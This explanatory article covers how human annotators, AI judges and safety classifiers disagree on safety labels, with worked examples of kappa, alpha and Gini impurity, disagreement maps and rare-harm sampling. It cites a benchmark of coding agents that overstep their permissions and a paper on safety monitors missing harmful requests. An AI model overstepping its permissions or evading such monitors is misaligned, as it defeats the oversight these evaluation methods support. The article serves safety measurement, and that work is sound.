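# Where annotators, AI judges and safety classifiers disagree, and how to spend labels on it

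## The three kinds of oversight signal and how their agreement is measured

Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems have to decide, at very large scale, whether requests and replies are safe. No single method covers all of these decisions, so people label some cases, general language models grade others, and small specialised models score live traffic. An oversight signal is any label, grade or score that developers use to supervise an AI system. Developers need these signals in training to show a model which behaviour is acceptable, in evaluation to grade a finished system, and in deployment to decide whether to block an exchange.

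Annotators, AI judges and safety classifiers mostly agree on requests that are plainly harmless or plainly harmful, and often disagree on those in between. Labels cost money, so a team has to choose which cases to label. That choice depends on what the three signals are and what the team can learn from an agreement score.

### Annotators, AI judges and safety classifiers

An annotator is a crowd worker, trained reviewer or subject expert who labels cases. Annotators usually receive each case with a written policy, codebook or set of guidelines that defines what is allowed, and they return a category, a rating or a preference between two answers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues had six German-speaking crowd workers label TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants by answering yes or no to whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration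 policy and whether it portrayed them negatively. This cost about 8 cents a comment. Labels cost more when the task is harder or the workers are less careful. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which asked people whether "they" was singular or plural in a sentence, reports 41 cents an example, or 93 cents per usable example after the researchers discarded part of the crowd's work. Experts cost even more and are harder to find. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies, but even they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

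An AI judge is a general language model prompted to grade or label a case. Its input is the prompt, which typically contains the rule, the request and the reply, and it can return a reason with its verdict. The cost of a label varies widely between models. Hakimi and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent per label for GPT-5.2. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) allows 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per example and estimates a cost of at most a quarter of a cent for a self-hosted model and about 36 cents for GPT-5.2 Pro. The latter is not far below the 41 pence that the same project paid for three crowd workers' labels. In video moderation, *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) puts a commercial model at 34% to 51% of the cost of a human label and a locally run one at about 7%.

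A safety classifier is a model trained to score prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people curate thousands of examples under a policy and the classifier infers the boundary between safe and unsafe from those examples, without being given the policy. The output is usually a number, and the operator picks the threshold above which a prompt or reply counts as unsafe. Because these models are fast and cheap to run, operators usually choose them to block unsafe content in deployment. The system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* examines both sides of a conversation, adds roughly 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

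The distinction between AI judges and safety classifiers has become less clear. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the written policy as an input and reasons about it, as a judge would, although OpenAI trained it specifically for safety classification. This reasoning makes it slower and more compute-intensive. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of its total compute on safety reasoning of this kind. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. The signals are also not independent, since a classifier learns from labels that people or other models wrote and reproduces their mistakes.

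### One question in three versions

In this invented example, a chatbot's written rule forbids helping anyone give another person a drug without that person's consent. The table shows verdicts on three questions about sleeping tablets from two annotators, an AI judge and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

| Question | Annotator A | Annotator B | AI judge | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take my sleeping tablet with yoghurt? | safe | safe | safe | 0.02 (safe) |
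| My father has dementia and spits out his sleeping tablet. Can I crush it into his yoghurt? | safe | unsafe | unsafe | 0.46 (safe) |
| How do I get a sleeping tablet into my date's drink without her noticing? | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 0.97 (unsafe) |

The yoghurt and date questions are clear cases, far from the rule's boundary. The question about the father is borderline, and neither the annotators, the AI judge nor the classifier made an obvious mistake on it. Annotator A pictures a carer following a prescription, while annotator B pictures a man who has not agreed to anything. The AI judge applied the rule literally, and the classifier's score would count as unsafe if the operator had set the threshold at 0.4.

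In practice, AI judges and safety classifiers can disagree widely. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six AI judges 300 questions that sought advice in regulated fields such as finance or asked for automated decisions about people. The share each judge called safe ranged from 13% to 81%. On 56 questions about violence, crime and similar harms, no judge called more than about 7% safe. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, called 64% of the first set and 29% of the second safe. Part of that spread comes from the answer options, because the judges had a middle category, "dual-use", that Llama Guard lacked. The judge that called 13% of the first set safe put 59% of it in that category. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, also found that disagreements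 concentrate on contested texts.

### Disagreement rate, kappa, alpha and Gini impurity

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate:

disagreement rate = cases with different verdicts / all cases that both signals judged

Raw agreement, written Po, is 1 minus the disagreement rate. Suppose an AI judge and a safety classifier review the same 1,000 requests. Each flags 50 as unsafe, and 30 of those 50 are the same requests.

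| | Classifier: unsafe | Classifier: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Judge: safe | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They differ on 40 requests, so the disagreement rate is 4% and raw agreement is 96%. Much of that would have happened anyway. Two signals that each flagged a random 5% of requests would both say "unsafe" on 0.05 × 0.05 of them and both say "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95, which makes a chance agreement, Pe, of 90.5%. Cohen's kappa removes this part:

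κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

The two signals achieved 58% of the agreement available beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For three or more signals, Fleiss' kappa has the same form, with Po averaged over every pair. Many papers call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", following a 1977 convention whose cut-offs rest on its inventors' opinion. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), for example, found a kappa of 0.66 between two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 to 0.48 for its other pairs of automated safety judges.

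Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Here Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement that chance would produce from the same stock of labels. For two classes, *RedactionBench* (2026) writes the terms out as

Do = (1/n) × Σ [2 × s × u / (m − 1)] and De = 2 × S × U / (n × (n − 1))

where the sum runs over cases, s and u are the "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts on one case, m is the number of verdicts on that case, S and U are the totals over all cases, and n is the total number of verdicts. In the example n is 2,000, S is 1,900 and U is 100. Each of the 40 split requests adds 2 to the sum, so Do is 80/2,000, or 0.04. De comes to 0.095, and alpha is 0.58, the same as kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement metrics, calls the two measures equivalent for two annotators with complete data. That is slightly too strong. They match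 here because both signals flag at the same rate; kappa works from each signal's own flag rate and alpha pools them, so the scores drift apart when one signal is much stricter. Alpha's practical advantage is that it copes with any number of signals and with gaps, which matters when not everyone has labelled everything.

Kappa and alpha each compress a whole set of cases into one number. To score a single case, take the share p of signals that call it unsafe and compute the Gini impurity:

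Gini impurity = 2p(1 − p)

This is the probability that two verdicts, drawn at random with replacement from those on the case, differ. It is 0 when all the verdicts are the same and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they are evenly split. The yoghurt and date questions both score 0. The question about the father, with two "unsafe" verdicts out of four, scores 0.5, and it would score 0.375 if annotator B's verdict changed.

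Agreement needs to be measured case by case because a score for the whole dataset doesn't show which cases raters disagree on. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had pairs of students rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones, was 0.48. It rose to 0.70 when the researchers removed the tenth of replies on which the ratings were three or four points apart. Removing the worst disagreements was bound to raise kappa, but the size of the rise shows how much a small group of cases can lower the score for a whole dataset.

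### What rare harm does to the scores

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, and this distorts raw agreement. In the worked example, a signal that never flagged anything would agree with the AI judge on 950 of 1,000 requests. Its raw agreement would be 95%, one point below the real classifier's, but its kappa would be 0.

The kappa for a given raw agreement also depends on how rare flags are. If the judge and the classifier had each flagged 500 requests and still disagreed on 40, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.92. Published studies of AI judges also report different kappas for similar raw agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge matched human annotators on 86.7% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71, close to the 0.76 among the humans themselves. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 judges, reports that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot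 answers, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. These figures imply chance agreement of about 54% in the first study and 71% in the second. *Reliability without Validity* attributes its low kappas to balanced labels, but under the formula, balanced labels give the lowest chance agreement, and so the highest kappa for a given raw agreement, when two signals use the labels at similar rates.

Chance correction also makes kappa unstable when harm is rare, because the denominator 1 − Pe is small and each disagreement has a large effect. In a version of the worked example with only 100 requests, where each signal flags five and three of the flags coincide, kappa is still 0.58. If four flags coincide, it rises to 0.79, and if two do, it falls to 0.37. At the full 1,000 requests, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.71. With balanced labels and the same 40 disagreements,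 the interval would be about a fifth as wide.

Nakamura and colleagues saw this when the three of them each labelled the same samples of 100 political texts without training for the task. On a topic that few texts mentioned, they agreed 90% of the time and alpha was 0.37, while on fiscal policy they agreed 88% of the time and alpha was 0.73. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found more extreme cases when they checked whether a judge gives the same safety verdict on a reply after translation. On the regulated-advice questions, one judge's verdicts matched across six languages 98.7% of the time, with an alpha of 0.09. Another judge's verdicts matched every time, and alpha was undefined because identical labels make the expected disagreement zero. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, a single judge had a kappa of 0.85 against humans on one kind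 of violation and about −0.02 on another, and the paper attributes the near-zero scores largely to how rare those violations were.

A low kappa on rare harm can therefore mean either that the signals find different harmful cases or that the sample held too few harmful cases to tell. The four counts in the table above separate these readings better than any coefficient, so they are worth publishing alongside it. The shortage is severe in real traffic. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thinking and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the higher rate, a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain an average of 0.5 relevant messages, and collecting 50 would take about 100,000.

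### Which cases should get the labels

A team with a fixed number of human labels has to decide which cases people will read. Using all the labels on borderline cases is tempting because a person's verdict on the question about the father settles a case that the signals leave open, while a verdict on the date question only confirms an answer they already agree on.

This reasoning is partly right for training. A training label is useful to the extent that it changes the model, and labelling one more harmless yoghurt question will hardly change a classifier that already scores such questions at 0.02. But if annotators A and B would keep giving opposite answers about the father, a single label trains the classifier on one person's opinion.

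Evaluation usually aims instead to estimate how often a system fails on real traffic. Suppose the signals disagree on 4% of traffic, and the classifier is wrong on half of those cases and on 1% of the rest. Its true error rate is about 3%. A team that labelled only the disagreements would measure an error rate of 50% and miss the third of all errors that occur where the signals agree. OpenAI deliberately selects difficult conversations for its mental-health tests. An updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour in 92% of them, but OpenAI warns that such error rates do not represent average traffic.

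Evaluation labels also deserve more checking than training labels, because a wrong evaluation label makes a system's correct answer count as an error, while one wrong training label has little effect among thousands of others. Hakimi and colleagues gave each of their 3,800 training comments to one crowd worker and each of their 1,200 evaluation comments to three or six, so more than half of the human judgements went to less than a quarter of the comments.

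Much weaker labels may be enough to choose between two hate-speech detectors, but they cannot show how often either one fails. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) had three small language models label hate speech without giving them a definition of it. Their average kappa with the human majority was between 0.10 and 0.13, yet their labels ranked competing detectors in much the same order as the human labels did.

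## How to map disagreement across a set of cases

A disagreement map plots the disagreement rate against severity, from plainly harmless cases to plainly harmful ones. Making one takes five steps:

1. Sample cases from real traffic, with extra cases from the parts where harm is likely, and record how much of the traffic each part makes up.
2. Place every case on an axis from harmless to harmful, using something other than the verdicts under comparison.
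3. Collect a verdict on every case from each signal independently.
4. Divide the axis into bands and plot the disagreement rate in each band.
5. Reweight the cases to match real traffic.

Annotators' verdicts are independent only if they don't discuss the cases with each other. Nakamura and colleagues labelled their texts without discussing the difficult ones, because discussion would have given the three of them shared interpretations that the language models lacked. Each band also needs a fair number of cases. If two signals disagree on 27% of the 50 cases in a band, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, and a band of 200 cases would halve it.

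### Why disagreement should peak in the middle

A simple model predicts the shape of the map. Give each case a severity s between 0 and 10. A signal reads that severity with a random error e, and flags the case if the result exceeds its threshold t:

flag if s + e > t

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the signal flags the case with probability p = Φ(s − t), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Two signals with independent errors then disagree with probability

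d = p₁ × (1 − p₂) + p₂ × (1 − p₁)

Suppose both thresholds are at 5 and the two signals err independently. At severity 5, each signal flags half the cases, so they disagree on half. At severity 6, each flags 84% and they disagree on 27%. At severity 7, they disagree on only 4%. The signals are equally error-prone at every severity, but far from the threshold only a large error changes the verdict.

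Now suppose one signal has a threshold of 4 and the other a threshold of 6. At severity 5, the stricter one flags 84% of cases and the more lenient one 16%, and they disagree on 73%. Two signals with the same threshold and independent errors can disagree on at most half the cases in a band, so a disagreement rate well above 50% suggests the thresholds differ.

Signals often share errors. A classifier trained on an annotator's labels can repeat the annotator's errors, and two AI judges trained on similar data may misread the same request in the same way. The table adds a correlation of 0.5 between the two signals' errors.

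| Severity | Both thresholds at 5, independent errors | Both thresholds at 5, correlated errors | Thresholds at 4 and 6, independent errors | Thresholds at 4 and 6, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 7 | 4% | 4% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 or 6 | 27% | 19% | 50% | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% | 73% | 69% |

When two signals tend to make the same errors, the peak in disagreement flattens if their thresholds are the same and barely changes if their thresholds differ. Two signals with the same threshold and identical errors would show no disagreement anywhere on the map, but both would still miss 16% of the cases at severity 6. A low disagreement rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the signals make different errors.

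Both kinds of disagreement occur in real data. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and an AI judge labeled the same 1,050 exchanges. One person called 161 of them harmful, the other 103 and the judge 163. We can use these totals and the agreement rates to calculate how many exchanges only one member of each pair flagged. The two people disagreed on 78 exchanges, and the person with 161 flags alone called 68 of those harmful, which is the pattern different thresholds would produce. The same person and the judge disagreed on 48 exchanges, of which the person flagged 23 and the judge 25, as we would expect from two signals with similar thresholds and some random error.

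Rewording a rule can also move a threshold. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five AI judges a strict and a lenient version of one safety policy, covering the same risks. Depending on the judge, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed. In total, 515 verdicts changed from unsafe to safe and one changed from safe to unsafe.

The model's main simplification is to assume the same amount of error in every case. A request that leaves out important context, such as the question about the father's sleeping tablet, probably has more. If both signals made errors twice as large on some cases of severity 7, they would disagree on 27% of those cases instead of 4%. A second bump in the map, away from the middle, is therefore a reason to read the cases there.

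### How the choice of axis can create the peak

If a team places cases on the axis by averaging the ratings it has already collected, and then uses those same ratings to measure disagreement, it will find a peak in the middle almost regardless of what the ratings are.

This happens because rating scales have ends. If several people rate a case from 1 to 5 and their average is 1.2, nearly all of them must have answered 1, so they can't have disagreed much. In general,

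variance ≤ (mean − minimum) × (maximum − mean)

On a 1-to-5 scale, the mean rating limits how large the variance can be. At a mean of 1.2 the variance can be at most 0.2 × 3.8, or 0.76, while at a mean of 3 it can reach 4. For safe/unsafe verdicts, the share of unsafe verdicts on a case determines its Gini impurity, so plotting impurity against that share gives the same arch for every dataset.

Grouping cases by their votes and then measuring disagreement with the same votes can produce what looks like a disagreement map even when no case is more contested than any other. Suppose five annotators label every case by tossing a coin. If the cases are grouped by their number of "unsafe" votes, the share of annotator pairs that disagree is 0% for cases with no votes or five, 40% for cases with one or four, and 60% for cases with two or three. A sixth annotator who also tossed a coin would disagree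 with the majority on about half the cases in every group, so a plot of the sixth annotator's disagreement rate would be roughly flat.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) makes this mistake. It plots the spread of several AI judges' scores against their average, finds an arch, calls this "the healthy pattern" and counts it as evidence that its scoring guide measures the quality of emotional support. But the coin-tossers would also have produced an arch. The paper also finds that the judges rank the systems in a similar order, which is better evidence because random scores would not produce that agreement.

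For *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran three safety classifiers on requests and replies about images, and sorted the 12 possible combinations of verdicts into five levels. The safest and least safe levels require all three classifiers to agree, while the three levels between them contain only disagreements. The scale may be useful for training a new classifier, but it can't be used to test whether those three classifiers disagree most in the middle, because their disagreement defines the middle levels.

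A different definition of intermediate cases can reverse the pattern and make them look easier than the rest. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose between allowing, warning, sending to review and refusing. They agreed on 86% of 27,819 cases overall and on 91% of the "intermediate" ones, but a case counted as intermediate only if both annotators had chosen to warn or review. That excludes every case where one chose to warn or review and the other allowed or refused. If a single "warn" or "review" had been enough, agreement on the intermediate cases could have been as low as 56%, depending on how many of the remaining disagreements were between allowing and refusing.

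Psychologists and linguists have argued about the same problem in word ratings. Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, studied a collection in which 25 people rated each word from abstract (1) to concrete (5). Plots of the spread against the average show little spread at the ends and a lot in the middle. An average of 3 can mean that people found a word semi-concrete, or that half of them answered 1 and half answered 5. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, point out that in ratings of how male or female words seem, "name" and "bridegroom" both average about 4 on a seven-point scale, but people agree that "name" is neutral and split over "bridegroom". A team should therefore look at the individual ratings as well as the average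 for cases in the middle band.

The "name" example also shows that the arch is partly real when it appears, because the formula sets only a maximum and actual disagreement can fall well below it. As a remedy, *Sidelining the Mean* (Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues, 2018) proposed dividing the observed spread by the largest spread possible at that average. This works for ratings on a long scale but doesn't help with safe/unsafe verdicts. Their spread is always the largest possible for their average, so the ratio is 1 for every case that splits the signals.

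Taylor and colleagues prefer to fit a model much like the threshold model above. It estimates a hidden position for each item and the thresholds between ratings, and an extended version also estimates each item's hidden spread. In their simulations, this recovered the items' true positions better than raw averages did. They also warn that a small spread at the end of a scale may occur because raters had no more extreme option, so people who seem to agree there might have disagreed on a longer scale. The method needs many ratings per case, which few safety teams have.

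### Placing cases without the verdicts under test

The simplest safeguard is to hold one rater out. Nakamura and colleagues used two of their three human coders to sort the texts, calling a text clear if the two agreed and ambiguous if they disagreed. They then compared each language model with the third coder, repeated this holding out each coder in turn, and averaged the results. This needs no new labels if three people have already labelled the cases. Raters who labelled by tossing a coin would fail this test.

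This method sorts cases crudely because it uses only two raters to do it. In the threshold model, two annotators with thresholds at 5 agree by chance on half the cases of severity 5, so half of the most borderline cases end up in the "clear" group. This makes the measured contrast between clear and ambiguous cases smaller than the real one. The held-out rater's mistakes also have to be independent of the other raters' mistakes. If a team sorts cases with two AI judges and holds out a third from the same family, their shared errors can bring back the artificial peak.

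A team can instead base the axis on other people's labels. Weng and colleagues used ASSEBench, a collection of records of what AI agents did, in which each of the 1,476 safety records has one human label under a strict reading and one under a lenient reading. They treated a record as ambiguous if the two labels differed. In the threshold model, these records lie between a low threshold and a high one, and the AI judges under test had no part in choosing them. However, this method gives only two groups, and someone else's strict and lenient readings may not match the team's own rule.

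Comparing cases in pairs gives a finer axis. Two people with different thresholds may disagree about whether a request is unsafe and still agree that it is worse than another request. To check their five levels, Wang and colleagues had three annotators each compare 500 pairs and choose the riskier item or a tie. When the items were at least two levels apart, the annotators chose the expected one 80% of the time and the opposite one 6% of the time. For neighbouring levels, the figures were 62% and 16%. The order of the levels is therefore roughly right, but their definition makes them useless for mapping the original classifiers' disagreement. A team that built its axis from comparisons would avoid that problem but would need many more human judgements.

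The remaining approach is to write the cases so that their order is known in advance. Under the rule against giving someone a drug without consent, a series might run:

- Can I crush my own sleeping tablet into yoghurt?
- My father asked me to crush his sleeping tablet into his yoghurt. Is that safe?
- My father has dementia and spits out his sleeping tablet. Can I crush it into his yoghurt?
- My father says he doesn't want his sleeping tablet. Can I hide it in his yoghurt?
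- How do I get a sleeping tablet into my father's yoghurt so that he won't wake up while I search his desk?

If an AI judge flags everything from the third question on in a series of increasingly harmful questions, and a classifier flags everything from the fourth on, their thresholds are one step apart. The team learns this without asking anyone to rate severity. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses a five-level series of this kind, from help setting a monthly budget to help laundering money from an illegal sale. *SafetyPairs* (2025) does something similar for images, with more than 1,500 pairs that an editing model produced and people checked. The two images in each pair differ only in the features that make one of them unsafe under a given policy.

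Good series are hard to write. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) had a language model write versions of 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, keeping the intent the same. Two AI judges had to agree on the order and on the intent, and 242 requests needed more than one attempt. The paper dropped 67 requests, including 29 that the writing model refused to handle and 24 whose two most explicit versions differed only in wording. Some requests can't have a less explicit version, because what they propose is harmful however politely it is worded. The versions also differed in length, with a median of 46 tokens for the least explicit and 20 for the middle ones, so a signal that reacts to length could seem to react to explicitness.

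Edited cases may also be unlike anything users write. For this reason, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a safety classifier, takes its harmless examples from realistic educational, journalistic, defensive and clinical requests. Edited series are best for locating a signal's threshold, but they can't show how many real cases lie near it. A team still needs a sample of traffic, with each case's position taken from a held-out rater or from other people's comparisons.

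### Sampling when harm is rare

A purely random sample of traffic gives an unbiased estimate of the overall rate but few cases from the middle of the axis upwards. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compared how consistently six language models labelled conversations under short and long definitions of harm. Harmful conversations were rare, with a base rate of only 0.88% for harassment, so for each category of harm the study used 200 conversations that an existing system had flagged as possibly harmful and 1,000 that it had classified as negative.

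Such a sample has far too many suspicious conversations, so the results need weights. If W is a stratum's share of traffic and d is the disagreement rate inside it, then

overall disagreement rate = W₁ × d₁ + W₂ × d₂

Suppose two judges disagree on 60 of the 200 suspected positives and 5 of the 1,000 negatives. The raw disagreement rate is 65 out of 1,200, or 5.4%. With the harassment weights, the rate is 0.0088 × 0.30 + 0.9912 × 0.005, which is 0.76%, or 7.6 per 1,000 conversations. A suspected positive is 60 times as likely to split the judges as a negative, but about two-thirds of the disagreements in real traffic are among the negatives because there are so many more of them.

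The same weights apply inside each band of the map, because a band may contain conversations from both strata. In this design, each negative represents more than 22 times as much traffic as each suspected positive. In Weng and colleagues' sample, half the ASSEBench records are ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the full collection, so each clear record should count nine times as much as an ambiguous one in any estimate for the collection.

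Even a balanced audit of a single judge needs this correction. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) had people check 76 replies that an AI judge had called safe and 76 that it had called unsafe. They disagreed with about 1.7% of the "safe" verdicts and 11.3% of the "unsafe" ones, for an average of 6.5%. If the judge called only 5% of real replies unsafe, the overall disagreement rate would be about 2.2%.

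Weighting can't correct for traffic that a sample leaves out. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected human labels for prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, so its annotators' kappa of 0.55 can't be reweighted into an estimate for all prompts. The Berlin and Swanda design could have a smaller gap of the same kind. They call their 1,000 negatives "conservative". If that means the existing system was confident about them, conversations just below its threshold are in neither stratum, and a disagreement map needs those most. Dividing all traffic into several bands by the existing system's score and sampling from every band would close the gap.

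The negatives, which are the large stratum, also account for most of the uncertainty. In the harassment sample, one extra disagreement among the negatives raises the estimate by about 1 per 1,000 conversations, while one among the suspected positives raises it by 0.04. With the long definition of harassment, Berlin and Swanda report that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 disagreed about users' intent on 0.7 conversations per 1,000, plus or minus 0.3. The models must have agreed on every sampled negative, because a single disagreement there would have added about 1. The interval comes from resampling the data, and resampling 1,000 agreements can only produce more agreements. But if the true disagreement rate among negatives were 3 per 1,000, a sample of 1,000 would still contain no disagreements about 5% of the time. The overall rate could therefore be several times higher than the interval suggests.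 Teams should publish the counts for each stratum next to the weighted rate, and label more negatives if they need a tighter estimate.

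## Evidence that disagreement gathers on borderline cases

The threshold model predicts that people, AI judges and safety classifiers disagree most on cases near a rule's line. Testing this requires cases sorted into clear and borderline without using the verdicts being tested, and few studies have them. The most careful of these studies uses political texts. Studies of hate speech, Reddit comments and chatbot replies also mostly support the prediction, but they contain many disagreements over cases that were not close to the line.

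### The held-out test on political texts

Nakamura and colleagues took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political-science studies, such as whether a text discusses taxes or gun control, and drew 100 texts at random for each question. Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B (a small model from 2024) to GPT-5.5, labelled the texts. The three researchers, all doctoral students trained in political science, labelled the same texts using the same codebooks. Each of 165 crowd workers also labelled 20 texts from a single study.

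The models agreed less with the researchers on questions where the researchers agreed less with one another. The researchers' alpha with one another ranged from 0.87 on negative campaigning to −0.02 on emotive rhetoric. In the seven studies where it was above 0.4, it averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the researchers. In the other seven, the researchers' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models' alphas with the researchers were between 0.29 and 0.44.

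To find out whether the models also struggled with the same texts, Nakamura and colleagues compared each model with the held-out researcher after the other two had sorted the texts. This avoids the ceiling on agreement that would arise if a text counted as ambiguous whenever the three researchers split and models were scored against all three. On a 2–1 split, a model can match at most two of the three researchers. A model that always sided with the majority would therefore score 67% on ambiguous texts and 100% on unanimous ones, and would appear to struggle with ambiguity without making any mistakes.

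| | People agreed on the text | People split on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Models' agreement with the held-out person, more reliable studies | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Models' agreement with the held-out person, less reliable studies | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Gini impurity across the 13 models, more reliable studies | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Gini impurity across the 13 models, less reliable studies | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The last two rows compare the models only with one another, so they use all three researchers to sort the texts. Impurity would be about 0.075 if one model disagreed with the majority on every second text, and close to 0.250 if two did on every text.

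In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes". Even a model that answered "no" to everything in those studies would agree less with the held-out person on ambiguous texts, because that person is more likely to answer "yes" where someone else already has. But 13 models that always answered "no" would never disagree with one another, so the rise in impurity must come from models that respond differently to the texts.

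The crowd workers, who took no part in sorting the texts, provide a further check. Their impurity was 10 percentage points higher on texts that split the researchers than on texts that did not. It was 14 points higher on the ten texts in each study that most divided the models than on the ten that divided them least. For most models, small prompt changes also altered answers more often on the texts that split people.

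However, the overlap is far from complete. On ambiguous texts, the models agreed with the held-out person about two-thirds of the time, and an impurity of 0.25 is only half the maximum. All 13 models must have given nearly the same answer on many texts that split two people. Some of those splits were probably one person's mistake. In other cases, the models may have agreed because they were trained on similar data. A team that looks for borderline cases by comparing AI judges will find many but miss some.

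None of the 14 questions concerns safety, and the study included no safety classifier. The people who wrote the political texts were not trying to get past a filter, as some chatbot users are. The researchers also labelled without training or discussion, and clearer instructions reduced disagreement in the one study that tried them. The contrast may therefore be smaller in a team with a well-tested rule.

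### Hate speech and Reddit moderation

Data sets that keep every annotator's label, not just the majority verdict, allow a similar check on safety material. ChaosNLI (2020), an early example from outside safety, has 100 labels for each of several thousand sentence pairs. DICES (2023) contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations on a graded scale, along with the raters' demographics. HateXplain has only three labels per post but covers about 20,000 posts, which crowd workers labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal.

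Annotators disagreed on nearly half of the HateXplain posts. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) report that 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%) were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", with no votes for "normal". They conclude that disagreement concentrates at this boundary. That share is higher than random labelling would produce, but not by a wide margin. Each of the 950 posts has a majority label, so two annotators chose one label and the third chose another. With three possible pairs of labels, random answers would put about a third of the disputes on each pair.

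Which posts are borderline also depends on the rule. If a platform removes both hate speech and offensive posts, the 405 posts are clear cases, because all three annotators would remove them. The borderline cases are then the other 545, where the annotators disagreed about whether the post was normal.

The rates for each label fit the threshold model better. Annotators disagreed on 36% of posts with a "normal" majority, 51% of those with a "hate speech" majority and 68% of those with an "offensive" majority. The rate is highest for "offensive" partly because it is the middle label, so annotators can depart from it in two directions. Annotators also highlighted the words that led them to their labels. In 58% of the pairs who labeled one of the 405 posts differently, the two annotators shared at least half of the highlighted words, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same ones. These annotators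 seem to have relied on the same evidence but applied different thresholds, although with three labels per post, Muhumuza and colleagues cannot rule out that some disagreements were mistakes.

They then trained a small classifier on the majority labels. It matched the majority on 80% of the posts on which annotators agreed and 58% of the disputed ones. Training on the annotators' vote shares instead barely changed the gap. The comparison has no held-out annotator, but on a 2–1 split, one of the three annotators picked at random matches the majority only two-thirds of the time, so 58% is much closer to human performance than the drop from 80% suggests. The classifier's confidence was a poor indicator of its errors, averaging 71% on those of the 405 boundary posts that it got wrong.

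*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) draws on 4.3 million decisions by Reddit moderators to approve or remove content, taken from 24 communities that publish their moderation logs. It counts a case as disputed if at least two moderators made opposite decisions, and about one decision in seven belonged to a disputed case. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases for which moderators had recorded a reason, and about 5% of the undisputed ones. Formatting violations, which leave little to interpret, were mostly undisputed.

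Most of the disputes had a more mundane cause. In 87% of them, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment that was clearly not borderline because its filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren" in "entrenched". The paper also reports that cases with a bot make up only 46% of the disputed decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the 87%, but bots were involved in a large share by either count.

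Alipour and colleagues also gave six language models each community's rules and asked them to approve or remove 24,000 sampled items. They scored the models by macro-F1, which weights approvals and removals equally and would be about 0.5 for guessing. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 where people had corrected a bot, and 0.51 where human moderators had overruled one another. Disputes among people were therefore much harder for the model than disputes with bots, though both appear in the logs as disagreement.

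The model also scored about 0.51 on undisputed bot decisions, many of which moderators may never have looked at. A case with no recorded disagreement is not necessarily clear-cut, because it may have received only one verdict.

### Chatbot replies

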